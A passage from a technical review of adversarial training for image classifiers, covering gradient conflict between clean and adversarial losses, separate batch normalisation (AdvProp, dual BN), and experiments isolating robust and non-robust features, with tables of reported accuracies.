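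Xue and colleagues used Square, a black-box attack that needs no gradients, to argue that gradient masking did not produce their results. Their network scored 73.4% under Square with a target of 0.8. However, a network with no adversarial training scored 70.3%, slightly above the equal-weights network's 68.1%, so the attack was too weak to distinguish robust networks from vulnerable ones.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* passed peer review and appeared at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025. The main text of the published version keeps the same PGD and AutoPGD figures and has no table of AutoAttack scores. Its CIFAR-100 plots do include AutoAttack, and Xue and colleagues describe the gains on CIFAR-100 as more limited than on CIFAR-10.

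### Conflict with an invariance loss

Waseda and colleagues studied networks trained to produce similar features for a clean image and its attacked version. Their starting point was a loss with three parts:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{cls}}(x_{\text{adv}})+\beta\,L_{\text{cls}}(x)+\gamma\,D(z_{\text{adv}},z)$$

The first two parts penalise classification errors on the attacked and clean images. The invariance loss $D$, weighted here by $\gamma$, penalises the distance between their features, $z_{\text{adv}}$ and $z$. They measured the conflict between the gradient of the invariance loss and the gradient of the two classification losses together, not the conflict between clean and adversarial gradients.

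In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.06, and the gradients conflicted for more than 40% of the parameters. When Waseda and colleagues varied the batch size, about half the parameters had conflicting gradients at every size, and the share appeared to rise with larger batches. They concluded that the conflict holds across the whole data distribution and is not caused by small batches.

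But two unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs on about half their parameters by chance. Together with a cosine near zero, a share of about half suggests that the invariance loss and the classification losses were mostly unrelated, not strongly opposed. Counting parameters also ignores the size of each one's gradient. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the parameters in a vision transformer received 67.7% of the total adversarial gradient. In such a network, gradients could conflict on half the parameters but agree on the few where they are large.

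Those few parameters mattered for both kinds of image. When Wang, Ding and Wang set the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained network, accuracy under PGD fell from 43.6% to 3.7% and clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 29.8%. When they set a random 5% to zero instead, accuracy under PGD was 39.5% and clean accuracy was 81.8%.

#### One-sided loss and split normalisation

An ordinary invariance loss moves the clean and attacked features towards each other. If a useful feature has a value of 1.0 on the clean image and 0.2 on the attacked one, the loss moves both values towards 0.6, which improves the attacked feature but makes the clean one worse. Waseda and colleagues instead treat the clean features as constants when computing the gradient of the invariance loss (a stopped gradient), so the loss directly moves only the attacked value, towards 1.0. The clean value can still change indirectly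 because the network uses the same weights for both images.

To check this explanation, they trained with each half of the invariance loss separately. Moving clean features towards attacked ones produced strong conflict with classification, while moving attacked features towards clean ones largely removed it.

They also split batch normalisation, using separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images during training and sharing all the other weights. The two kinds of image have different batch averages, so shared normalisation layers may suit neither. At test time, every image goes through the normalisation layers trained on attacked images, so the network does not need to recognise attacks.

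The ResNet-18 ablations show how much each change contributed. Each pair of scores gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The cosine is between the classification and invariance gradients.

| Stopped gradient | Split normalisation | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | Cosine | CIFAR-100, clean / attacked | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.9 / 46.5 | 0.06 | 60.2 / 19.7 | 0.00 |
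| Yes | No | 82.5 / 45.2 | 0.68 | 61.6 / 20.2 | 0.58 |
| No | Yes | 84.4 / 48.0 | 0.14 | 62.4 / 22.5 | −0.03 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.5 / 49.3 | 0.59 | 67.0 / 22.3 | 0.40 |

On CIFAR-10, the stopped gradient alone raised the cosine from 0.06 to 0.68 but slightly lowered both accuracy scores. Split normalisation alone improved both scores on both datasets while barely changing the cosine. Reducing the conflict was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to improve accuracy.

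Waseda and colleagues explain that stopping the gradient weakens the pull between clean and attacked features, so the features drift apart and shared normalisation works even less well. But with split normalisation, stopping the gradient raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. It also raised the AutoAttack score by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, but lowered it by 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

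These gains are consistent with conflict being harmful, but stopping the gradient also means the network no longer learns to make clean features resemble corrupted ones, which could help even if conflict did no damage. The higher cosine is unsurprising, because giving an attacked image the features of its clean original is close to classifying it correctly.

The full method applies the invariance loss at several layers and adds a small network that predicts clean features from attacked ones. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 scored 87.8% on clean images and 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.8% and 42.4% for standard adversarial training. Waseda and colleagues presented the work at ICLR in 2025.

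The trade-off remained. With a larger network, the full method scored 90.9% on clean images and 50.8% on attacked ones. TRADES, an earlier method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, scored 84.3% and 51.8%. The full method was 6.6 points more accurate on clean images but 1 point less accurate on attacked ones.

In another test, Waseda and colleagues made clean and attacked images share layers up to a chosen depth and gave them separate layers after that. Completely separate networks worked better than shared layers with the plain invariance loss, but sharing worked better with the one-sided loss and split normalisation. Whether sharing weights between clean and attacked images is harmful therefore depends on the loss and the normalisation.

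### Why conflict appears at a minimum

Conflict is also expected in any well-trained network that faces a trade-off, whatever the cause of that trade-off. At a minimum of the weighted sum $\lambda L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the gradient of the sum is zero, since otherwise a small step against it would lower the sum. The two weighted gradients therefore cancel:

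$$g_{\text{adv}}=-\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,g_{\text{clean}}$$

Unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 and $\mu$ equals $2|g_{\text{clean}}||g_{\text{adv}}|$, the largest value possible for gradients of those lengths.

A network with a single weight $w$ shows how gradient conflict develops during training. Let the clean loss be $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$, and the adversarial loss be $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=-1$.

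| $w$ | Clean gradient | Adversarial gradient | Clean loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose training starts at $w = 3$ and gives the losses equal weight. Until $w$ reaches 1, both losses fall and their gradients point in the same direction. Below 1 the gradients conflict, because lowering the adversarial loss raises the clean loss. Training ends at 0, where the gradients are exactly opposed. The trade-off exists because the two losses have different minima, not because their gradients conflict.

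The projection rule would follow the clean gradient from 3 to 1 and stop there. At 1 the clean gradient is zero, so $\mu$ is zero, compared with 2 for equal-weights training, but the adversarial loss is four times as high as with equal weights. The rule reduced the measured conflict by reaching a different compromise, which could also plausibly explain the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10.

The argument extends beyond weighted sums. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) treats clean accuracy and several kinds of robustness as separate objectives and looks for a Pareto-optimal network, which cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. With one clean and one adversarial loss, a small step can lower both if their gradients are non-zero and don't point in exactly opposite directions. At a Pareto-optimal network, the gradients must therefore be exactly opposed unless at least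 one of them is zero. Such networks will usually show complete conflict, although Xue and colleagues blame conflict for keeping weighted sums from reaching them.

Measurements on real networks may not match this argument exactly. It applies to gradients over the full training set at an exact minimum, but researchers usually measure single batches and stop training earlier. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, adds another term to the sum, so the clean and adversarial gradients need not cancel exactly. The argument also does not apply to a network trained only on adversarial images, because its adversarial gradient approaches zero at a minimum whatever the direction of its clean gradient.

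### Evidence that could show harm from conflict

Conflict would cause lost accuracy if it kept training from reaching weights that are better for both clean and attacked images. To test this, researchers could train networks from the same starting weights with and without a method that removes conflict. They would need to vary how much the clean loss counts in ordinary adversarial training and compare robustness under AutoAttack at equal clean accuracy. If the modified training gave higher robustness across the whole range, it would have improved the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, rather than only shifting the balance between them.

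They would also need to control for update length. In the example with a cosine of −0.5, the projection rule's update is 1.44 times as long as the plain sum, so the rule could help or harm simply by acting as a higher learning rate. Another informative test would be to remove conflict only early in training, while both losses can still fall. If final accuracy improved, conflict at the end of training could not explain the improvement.

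Gradient surgery can only help by changing the path that training takes, because it has no effect at a minimum of the weighted sum. There the two gradients are exactly opposed, and removing the opposing part of each leaves nothing. The same limit applies to a later variant called CAGrad. In 2025, researchers applied CAGrad and two projection methods to detectors of faked speech, in *Addressing Gradient Misalignment in Data-Augmented Training for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025). The conflicting gradients, $g_x$ and $g_{\tilde x}$, came from original and altered recordings. CAGrad starts from the ordinary update $g_0$ and solves

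$$\max_g\ \min\{g_x\cdot g,\ g_{\tilde x}\cdot g\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad |g-g_0|\le c\,|g_0|$$

with $c$ below 1. It looks for an update near the ordinary one that most helps whichever loss would improve less. At a minimum, $g_0$ is zero, so the constraint makes $g$ zero too.

The most informative recent experiment is *ExGrad*, in which Ye and colleagues combine three gradients according to their measured effects. For every batch, they compute one gradient from clean images, one from adversarial images, and one from adversarial images after shifting the weights in a harmful direction. The third comes from an existing method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). They take a small trial step along each gradient, record how it changes the margin on adversarial images, and undo the step. An optimiser then chooses a coefficient for each gradient. The coefficients add up to 1 and may be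 negative, and a radius $R$ limits how far they can move from equal shares.

The optimiser soon gave the clean gradient a negative coefficient in nearly every batch, roughly the opposite of the projection rule. On CIFAR-100 with $R=0.8$, this raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points and the AutoAttack score by 1.8 points compared with AWP alone. On CIFAR-10, the results depended on the radius.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
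|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.6 | 56.5 | 51.1 |
| *ExGrad*, $R=0.8$ | 83.8 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| *ExGrad*, $R=1.0$ | 81.2 | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| *ExGrad*, $R=1.2$ | 79.8 | 59.2 | 50.0 |

A larger radius allowed stronger subtraction, which raised the PGD score but lowered clean accuracy and the AutoAttack score. Ye and colleagues repeated the training with updates of the same length as AWP's. Update length explained part of the improvement at larger radii, but not the gains at moderate ones.

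Even with the clean gradient subtracted, the combined update still tended to have a positive component along it, so a small step usually lowered the clean loss. Since the clean coefficient was negative, that component must have come from the other two gradients. For example, if the clean gradient has length 1 and each of the others has an inner product of 0.7 with it, coefficients of −0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 give a component of −0.2 + 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.64. In these classifiers, learning from adversarial images therefore usually helped on clean images too, at least for small steps, which makes it harder to attribute their lost clean accuracy to opposed gradients.

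## Separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images

When Waseda and colleagues gave clean and adversarial images separate normalisation layers, accuracy rose on both, although the measured conflict hardly changed. The idea comes from two 2019 ImageNet studies, in which a network trained on both kinds of image used the same convolution filters but separate normalisation layers. One study found that this preserved robustness, and the other found that training on adversarial images could raise accuracy on clean ones. But neither set of layers made the network both robust and as accurate as a standard one.

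### How batch normalisation treats a mixture

A convolutional layer outputs many channels, each holding one filter's responses across the image. Batch normalisation rescales every channel separately:

$$\hat x=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. At test time the layer uses running averages of these statistics, so an image's output does not depend on the other images in the batch. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned weights.

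Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. After normalisation with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, clean values average −0.71 and adversarial values average +0.71. Most networks then set negative values to zero. If each group is normally distributed, the channel stays active for 16% of clean values and 84% of adversarial ones. A different scale or shift cannot centre both groups, because it applies to both.

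Giving clean and adversarial images separate batch normalisation layers solves this, but it separates the scale and shift as well as the statistics. In the example, separating either the statistics or the scale and shift is enough.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean mean and deviation | Adversarial mean and deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared: 1 and 0 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
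| Separate | Shared: 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Shared | Clean: 1.41 and 1; adversarial: 1.41 and −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Separate scales and shifts also allow a channel to have a scale of 1 on clean images and 0 on adversarial ones, which is what the classifier with one robust and one non-robust feature needed. Separate statistics alone cannot do this, because a shared scale and shift then give the channel the same mean and spread on both kinds of image.

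### Robustness on ImageNet

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an early attempt to bring adversarial training to ImageNet, recommended putting clean and adversarial images in the same batch. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), Xie and Yuille found that networks trained this way were much less robust than they appeared. They trained a ResNet-152 with a budget of 16 and tested it with targeted PGD, using a random wrong class as the target for each image. In the table, the clean path means the normalisation layers trained on clean images, and the adversarial path means those trained on adversarial ones.

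| Training images | Normalisation used in the test | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Single set | 78.9 | – | – |
| Adversarial | Single set | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| Both | Single set | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| Both | Adversarial path | 64.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| Both | Clean path | 79.3 | – | – |

The network with a single set of batch normalisation layers for both kinds of image appeared the most robust against a ten-step attack, but against a 2,000-step attack its accuracy was about half that of the network trained only on adversarial images. When the attack used in training was weakened to five steps, the single-set network scored 41.5% against ten steps and 0.0% against 2,000. Separate layers prevented most of this drop, but only on the adversarial path, where clean accuracy was 14.5 points lower than with standard training.

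Xie and Yuille explain the collapse with a "two-domain hypothesis", in which clean and adversarial images come from different distributions and one set of statistics fits the mixture badly. In their tests, a network with a single set of batch normalisation layers stayed robust at a budget of 8, and they suggest that smaller perturbations make the two distributions more alike.

For the network trained only on adversarial images, retuning just the normalisation layers on clean images raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to standard training. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from how the network scaled and combined its filters' outputs, and the filters themselves were still useful on clean images. However, filters trained on clean images scored 0% under attack after their normalisation layers were retuned on adversarial images.

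### AdvProp

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used separate batch normalisation layers to raise accuracy on clean images. Their method, AdvProp, processes each batch in three steps.

1. Attack the clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers (the adversarial path).
2. Compute the loss on the clean images through the main layers, and on the adversarial images through the auxiliary ones.
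3. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers after training, so all its reported gains come from the clean path. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy when the attacks used in training have a budget of 4.

| Network | Clean images only | Both, single set of layers | Both, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
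| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |

Training on adversarial images lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points when clean and adversarial images shared batch normalisation layers, but raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points when each had its own. The filters learned from both kinds of image in both cases, so learning from adversarial images need not harm clean accuracy even when a network shares nearly all its weights.

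The benefit also depended on the size of the network and the strength of the attack. EfficientNet-B7, a large network, scored 84.5% with standard training, 85.1% with adversarial images and a single set of layers, and 85.2% with AdvProp, so separate layers added only 0.1 points. The much smaller EfficientNet-B0 scored 77.3% with standard training. AdvProp raised this to 77.6% with an attack budget of 1 but lowered it to 77.1% with a budget of 4.

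Xie and colleagues used weak attacks, with budgets of 1 to 4 apart from one test at 6, and they report no accuracy under attack. They also did not measure gradients, and better clean accuracy does not rule out gradient conflict. They regard adversarial images as extra training data that reduces overfitting. Such data can raise the loss on the clean training images and still improve accuracy on new clean images, so the gradients could conflict throughout training while the network became more accurate.

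AdvProp also needs far more computation than standard training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that a version cut to 15 epochs lost much of the original's accuracy. It is therefore unclear how much of AdvProp's gain comes from the extra computation.

### AdvProp for detectors

*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on this. It applies AdvProp to EfficientDet, a family of detectors in sizes from D0 to D5. The resulting method, Det-AdvProp, chooses its adversarial images in the same way as MTD, usually with a one-step attack and a budget of 1. On the clean path, AP50 on clean COCO images rose from 52.4 to 52.9 for D0, from 65.3 to 66.3 for D3 and from 70.1 to 70.7 for D5.

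The remaining detector scores use COCO's stricter mAP, which averages over several overlap thresholds. D3 scored 46.8 with standard training and 47.6 with Det-AdvProp, which takes about three times as much computation. Tripling the length of standard training raised D3's score only to 47.0, so additional computation explains at most a small part of the gain. The smaller gains are less certain because Chen and colleagues chose the type of attack for each detector based on its clean accuracy. Untargeted attacks slightly lowered the scores of D0, D1 and D2, so the published gains for those detectors use targeted attacks.

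Adversarial training with MTD at the same budget lowered D3's score by 1.5 points, to 45.3. This does not isolate the effect of normalisation, because MTD's published method also leaves out clean images. The small drop does show how mild the attacks were, since adversarial training at a budget of 8 lowered detectors' scores on VOC by more than 20 points.

Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement when they gave classification attacks and localisation attacks their own batch normalisation layers. D3 scored 46.7, slightly below standard training. They suggest that the two additional sets of layers constrained the detector too strongly.

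AdvProp also failed to help as pre-training. Detectors with an AdvProp backbone did about as well on COCO as those with an ordinary one, and sometimes worse. Li, Chen and Hu's robust backbones did help, but the detectors that used them also went through adversarial training.

The paper measures robustness to natural corruptions such as blur and noise, where D3 improved from 28.8 to 30.8. It does not report mAP under adversarial attack.

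### Choosing a path at test time

A classifier's clean path has almost no robustness, even when training includes much stronger attacks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images with equal weight and tested both paths. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

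| Normalisation used in the test | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Single set | 88.1 / 49.8 / 7.0 | 93.7 / 29.9 / 0.5 |
| Separate, adversarial path | 82.8 / 51.3 / 46.2 | 61.8 / 31.7 / 23.1 |
| Separate, clean path | 94.9 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 94.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 22.5 for the score of 23.1.)

At a budget of 8, the same filters supported 94.9% accuracy on clean images and 46.2% under AutoAttack, but on different paths. This result helps decide between the two explanations of Dong and colleagues' measurements. A network can apparently hold features for both purposes in shared filters, but the difficulty is that one fixed weighting of those features does not suit both.

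Someone must therefore choose a path for each image without knowing whether it is adversarial. Choosing automatically would require something like RobustDet's discriminator, which an attacker can fool. Waseda and colleagues avoid the choice by using the adversarial path for every test image, which loses some clean accuracy.

The network with a single set of layers scored 49.8% under PGD at a budget of 8 but only 7.0% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. It may have learned to recognise the training attack and treat attacked images differently, much as RobustDet did with an explicit discriminator. That would lower both training losses without making the network robust, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

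### Statistics or learned scale and shift?

Zhang and colleagues next separated only the statistics, or only the scale and shift. The cells give clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Separate parts | Path | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Adversarial | 82.8 / 46.2 | 61.8 / 23.1 |
| Scale and shift | Adversarial | 81.9 / 44.6 | 60.0 / 23.4 |
| Statistics | Adversarial | 85.5 / 43.0 | 55.9 / 10.6 |
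| Statistics | Clean | 89.2 / 43.0 | 86.4 / 0.0 |

Giving clean and adversarial images separate scales and shifts provided nearly the full benefit at both perturbation budgets, while giving them separate statistics worked well only at the smaller budget. With separate statistics at that budget, the clean path scored 89.2% on clean images and 43.0% under AutoAttack, a good combination for a path that could be used for every image. At a budget of 16, the same path had no robustness.

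The results at the larger budget count against the two-domain hypothesis, and Zhang and colleagues also challenge its original evidence. Xie and Yuille had plotted the running statistics of the two paths and found large differences between them. However, the paths also had different scales and shifts in earlier layers, so their statistics would have differed even on identical images. When Zhang and colleagues passed both kinds of image through the same scales and shifts, the statistics were nearly the same. The means of 0 and 2 in the one-channel example are therefore much further apart than the means in their network.

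Random noise with the same budget of 16 changed the statistics about as much as an attack did. Yet the noise lowered a standard network's accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero. In another test, Zhang and colleagues normalised adversarial training images with statistics from clean images, and vice versa. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% for the usual arrangement.

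Work on medical images also suggests that the learned scale matters. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) found that the scales on the adversarial path shrank as training attacks became stronger, while those on the clean path stayed the same. The statistics may matter too. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used separate batch normalisation layers for simple and complex image augmentations. Separating only the statistics or only the learned parameters worked, but separating both worked best.

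Zhang and colleagues propose that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks that a network needs some way to reconcile, and separate normalisation is only one option. At a budget of 16, they kept a single set of normalisation layers and added a consistency penalty like the one in TRADES. With every weight shared, the network scored 68.9% on clean images and 23.6% under AutoAttack. It was slightly more robust than the adversarial path and 7 points more accurate on clean images.

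### Networks without batch normalisation

If mixed batch statistics caused the loss of robustness, networks that do not use them should remain robust. Group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, appeared to prevent this loss for Xie and Yuille. With all layers shared between clean and adversarial images, their network scored 67.5% on clean images and 39.0% against 2,000 steps of PGD.

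Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, found the opposite with a ResNet-50 at a budget of 4. Robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training when clean and adversarial images shared batch, group or layer normalisation, even though layer normalisation also works within each image. Using separate scales and shifts for the two kinds of image restored robust accuracy in every case, even when batch normalisation still shared its statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their stronger attack, which could push an image towards any wrong class. The earlier study's attack targeted one particular class, so it could miss errors involving other classes.

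Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed batch normalisation in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* and standardised each layer's weights instead of its outputs. Their method, NoFrost, trains on clean and adversarial images together and passes both through the same path. At a perturbation budget of 8, a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 74.1% on clean ImageNet images and 23.6% under PGD attack, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% for adversarial training with batch normalisation.

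NoFrost also outscored a network with separate normalisation, by 0.4 points on clean images and 12.0 points under AutoPGD. The other network's clean accuracy must have been about 73.6%, which suggests that the comparison used its clean path or something close to it, where low robustness is normal. The gradient-based attacks ran for only 20 steps, and Rebuffi and colleagues state that removing batch normalisation reduces robustness to stronger attacks. NoFrost shares all its weights between clean and adversarial images, like the networks that lost their robustness in Rebuffi and colleagues' tests.

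Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence, normally use layer normalisation, so they have no batch statistics to mix. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B16 transformer on ImageNet at a budget of 4 and tested it with 40-step PGD. In one version, the only separate part was the classification token, a learned vector that the network processes along with the patches.

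| Training images | Separate parameters | Mode used in the test | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Single | 82.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial | None | Single | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Both | None | Single | 82.4 | 0 |
| Both | Scales and shifts | Clean | 83.6 | 0 |
| Both | Scales and shifts | Robust | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Both | Classification token | Clean | 83.6 | 0.01 |
| Both | Classification token | Robust | 77.7 | 49.9 |

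The token has 768 values in a network of 86 million parameters. Changing only the token switched the network between high clean accuracy and substantial robustness, and the clean mode was again more accurate than a network trained only on clean images. Sharing still left the robust mode about 6 points less robust than a network trained only on adversarial images.

That cost depended on the weight given to each loss. When Rebuffi and colleagues reduced the weight of the clean loss from 0.5 to 0.4, clean accuracy in the clean mode rose from 83.6% to 83.8% and robust accuracy in the robust mode rose from 49.9% to 52.2%. Under a stronger combination of attacks, the robust mode scored 49.6%, compared with 54.2% for the network trained only on adversarial images. Between weights of 1 and 0.4, giving adversarial images more influence on the shared parameters improved both modes. Below 0.4, improving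 one mode made the other worse.

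## Experiments that isolate non-robust features

The networks with separate normalisation layers used the same filters for accurate and for robust predictions, but this does not show whether those filters separate robust from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues separated the features in the training data and found that a network can learn to classify clean images almost entirely from non-robust features. The separation is much less clear inside a trained network, where non-robust features may respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features use, and many features may share the same neurons.

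### A dataset of mostly robust features

Researchers cannot edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to determine which features to keep in each image. They built their robust dataset from CIFAR-10 in four steps.

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. For each training image $x$, record the activations $g(x)$ of the penultimate layer, which the final linear classifier uses as its features.
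3. Pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, so that its activations approach $g(x)$.
4. Give the resulting image the label of $x$.

Step 3 approximately solves

$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Because the starting image is random, what remains of it does not predict the new label on average. The predictive features should therefore be the ones the robust network uses. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another dataset the same way from a standard network.

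They then trained new networks on these datasets without any adversarial images and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set. Their budgets limit the overall length of the perturbation, measured with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3 out of 255.

| Training | Clean | Attacked, length 0.25 | Attacked, length 0.5 |
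|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset made the network substantially robust, even against attacks with up to 2,500 steps, but much less robust than the adversarially trained network. At the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 77% on the constructed training images, 62% on new images constructed in the same way, and 48% on real test images. Overfitting and the difference between constructed and real images therefore both contributed to the shortfall.

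This network became fairly robust without following an adversarial gradient in its own training, so conflict between clean and adversarial updates cannot have directly caused its 9.9-point loss of clean accuracy. Most of that loss may come from how the images were constructed, since the control network lost 7.6 points and gained no robustness. However, the network that guided the construction was itself adversarially trained, and any harm from conflict in that training could have carried over into the dataset.

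### A dataset labelled by non-robust features

For the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels as well as the images.

1. Train a standard network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in a fixed order.
3. Attack the image with 100 steps of PGD, within a length of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
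4. Label the attacked image with the target class.

For example, if birds get the label "cat", the new dataset contains pictures that look like birds to a person but have small perturbations towards "cat". These changes are too small to reverse the robust features, which still indicate a bird, so non-robust features must be mostly what connects the image to its new label.

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled images. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

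| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The next-class result is more surprising because the robust features in that dataset consistently indicate the wrong class. A network that relied on them would label a clean image of a bird as a cat. But the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label for 43.7% of clean test images and the next-class label for only 16.2%.

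The proportions reversed when Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of images and the shifted label for 65.5%. Attacks on a robust network produce few useful non-robust features, so the new network learned the robust features with the wrong labels. This control shows that the experiment can detect when a network relies on robust features.

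The results also help explain why adversarial images made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images from a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images were easier to fool with attacks made for the ResNet-50, which suggests that they and the ResNet-50 tend to learn similar non-robust features.

### Objections from 2019

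In a 2019 discussion of these experiments in the online journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation can slightly strengthen the robust features of its target class. With random targets, a network could learn from this "robust feature leakage" and appear to be using only non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found the effect small. Their own control suggests it is not negligible, because training on random-target images made with a robust network still gave 25.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

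But leakage cannot explain the next-class result, because the robust features in those images mostly favour the wrong label. The 43.7% score is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3% score.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not transfer between networks and showed that a new network cannot learn to classify from them. Some adversarial images therefore exploit faults in one network and contain no useful feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every adversarial image depends on them. So removing all non-robust features from a dataset might still leave a network open to attack.

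### Do the features work only for supervised learning?

A more recent objection concerns the word "useful". Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning, not only when a network learns from labels. They built robust and non-robust datasets by matching activations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them with three methods that do not use labels:

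- Contrastive learning, which gives altered versions of the same image similar representations.
- Masked image modelling, which predicts hidden patches from the rest of the image.
- Diffusion, which learns to remove noise from images.

Li, Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial images made for a network trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning.

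This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it. Their definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label, and training without labels does less to reward learning a faint pattern that predicts them. For instance, when a model is trained to fill in missing patches, reproducing patterns that barely change the pixels does little to reduce its training error. Detectors and most classifiers learn their final task from labels, so such patterns can still contribute to their clean accuracy.

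The way the non-robust images were made may also explain part of the weak result. The examples shown by Li, Wang and colleagues started from random noise. When Ilyas and colleagues started from noise, even supervised training on the non-robust dataset gave only 45.6% accuracy, compared with 87.7% when they started from photographs.

Li, Wang and colleagues also question whether training on the robust dataset makes networks robust. Networks that learned from it without labels had little robustness under AutoAttack, and the supervised network had only limited robustness when the attack capped the change to each pixel. The original dataset came from a network trained to resist perturbations of limited overall length, so this partly tested robustness to a different kind of attack. Still, the results suggest that robust training data does not guarantee a robust network, and that how the network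 learns also matters.

### Biomedical images

Useful non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays, with a per-pixel budget of 4. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The robust features column comes from adversarial training.

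| Dataset | All features | Mainly robust features | Non-robust features only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 88.6 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 11 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | – | 83.7 | 81.6 | 50 |

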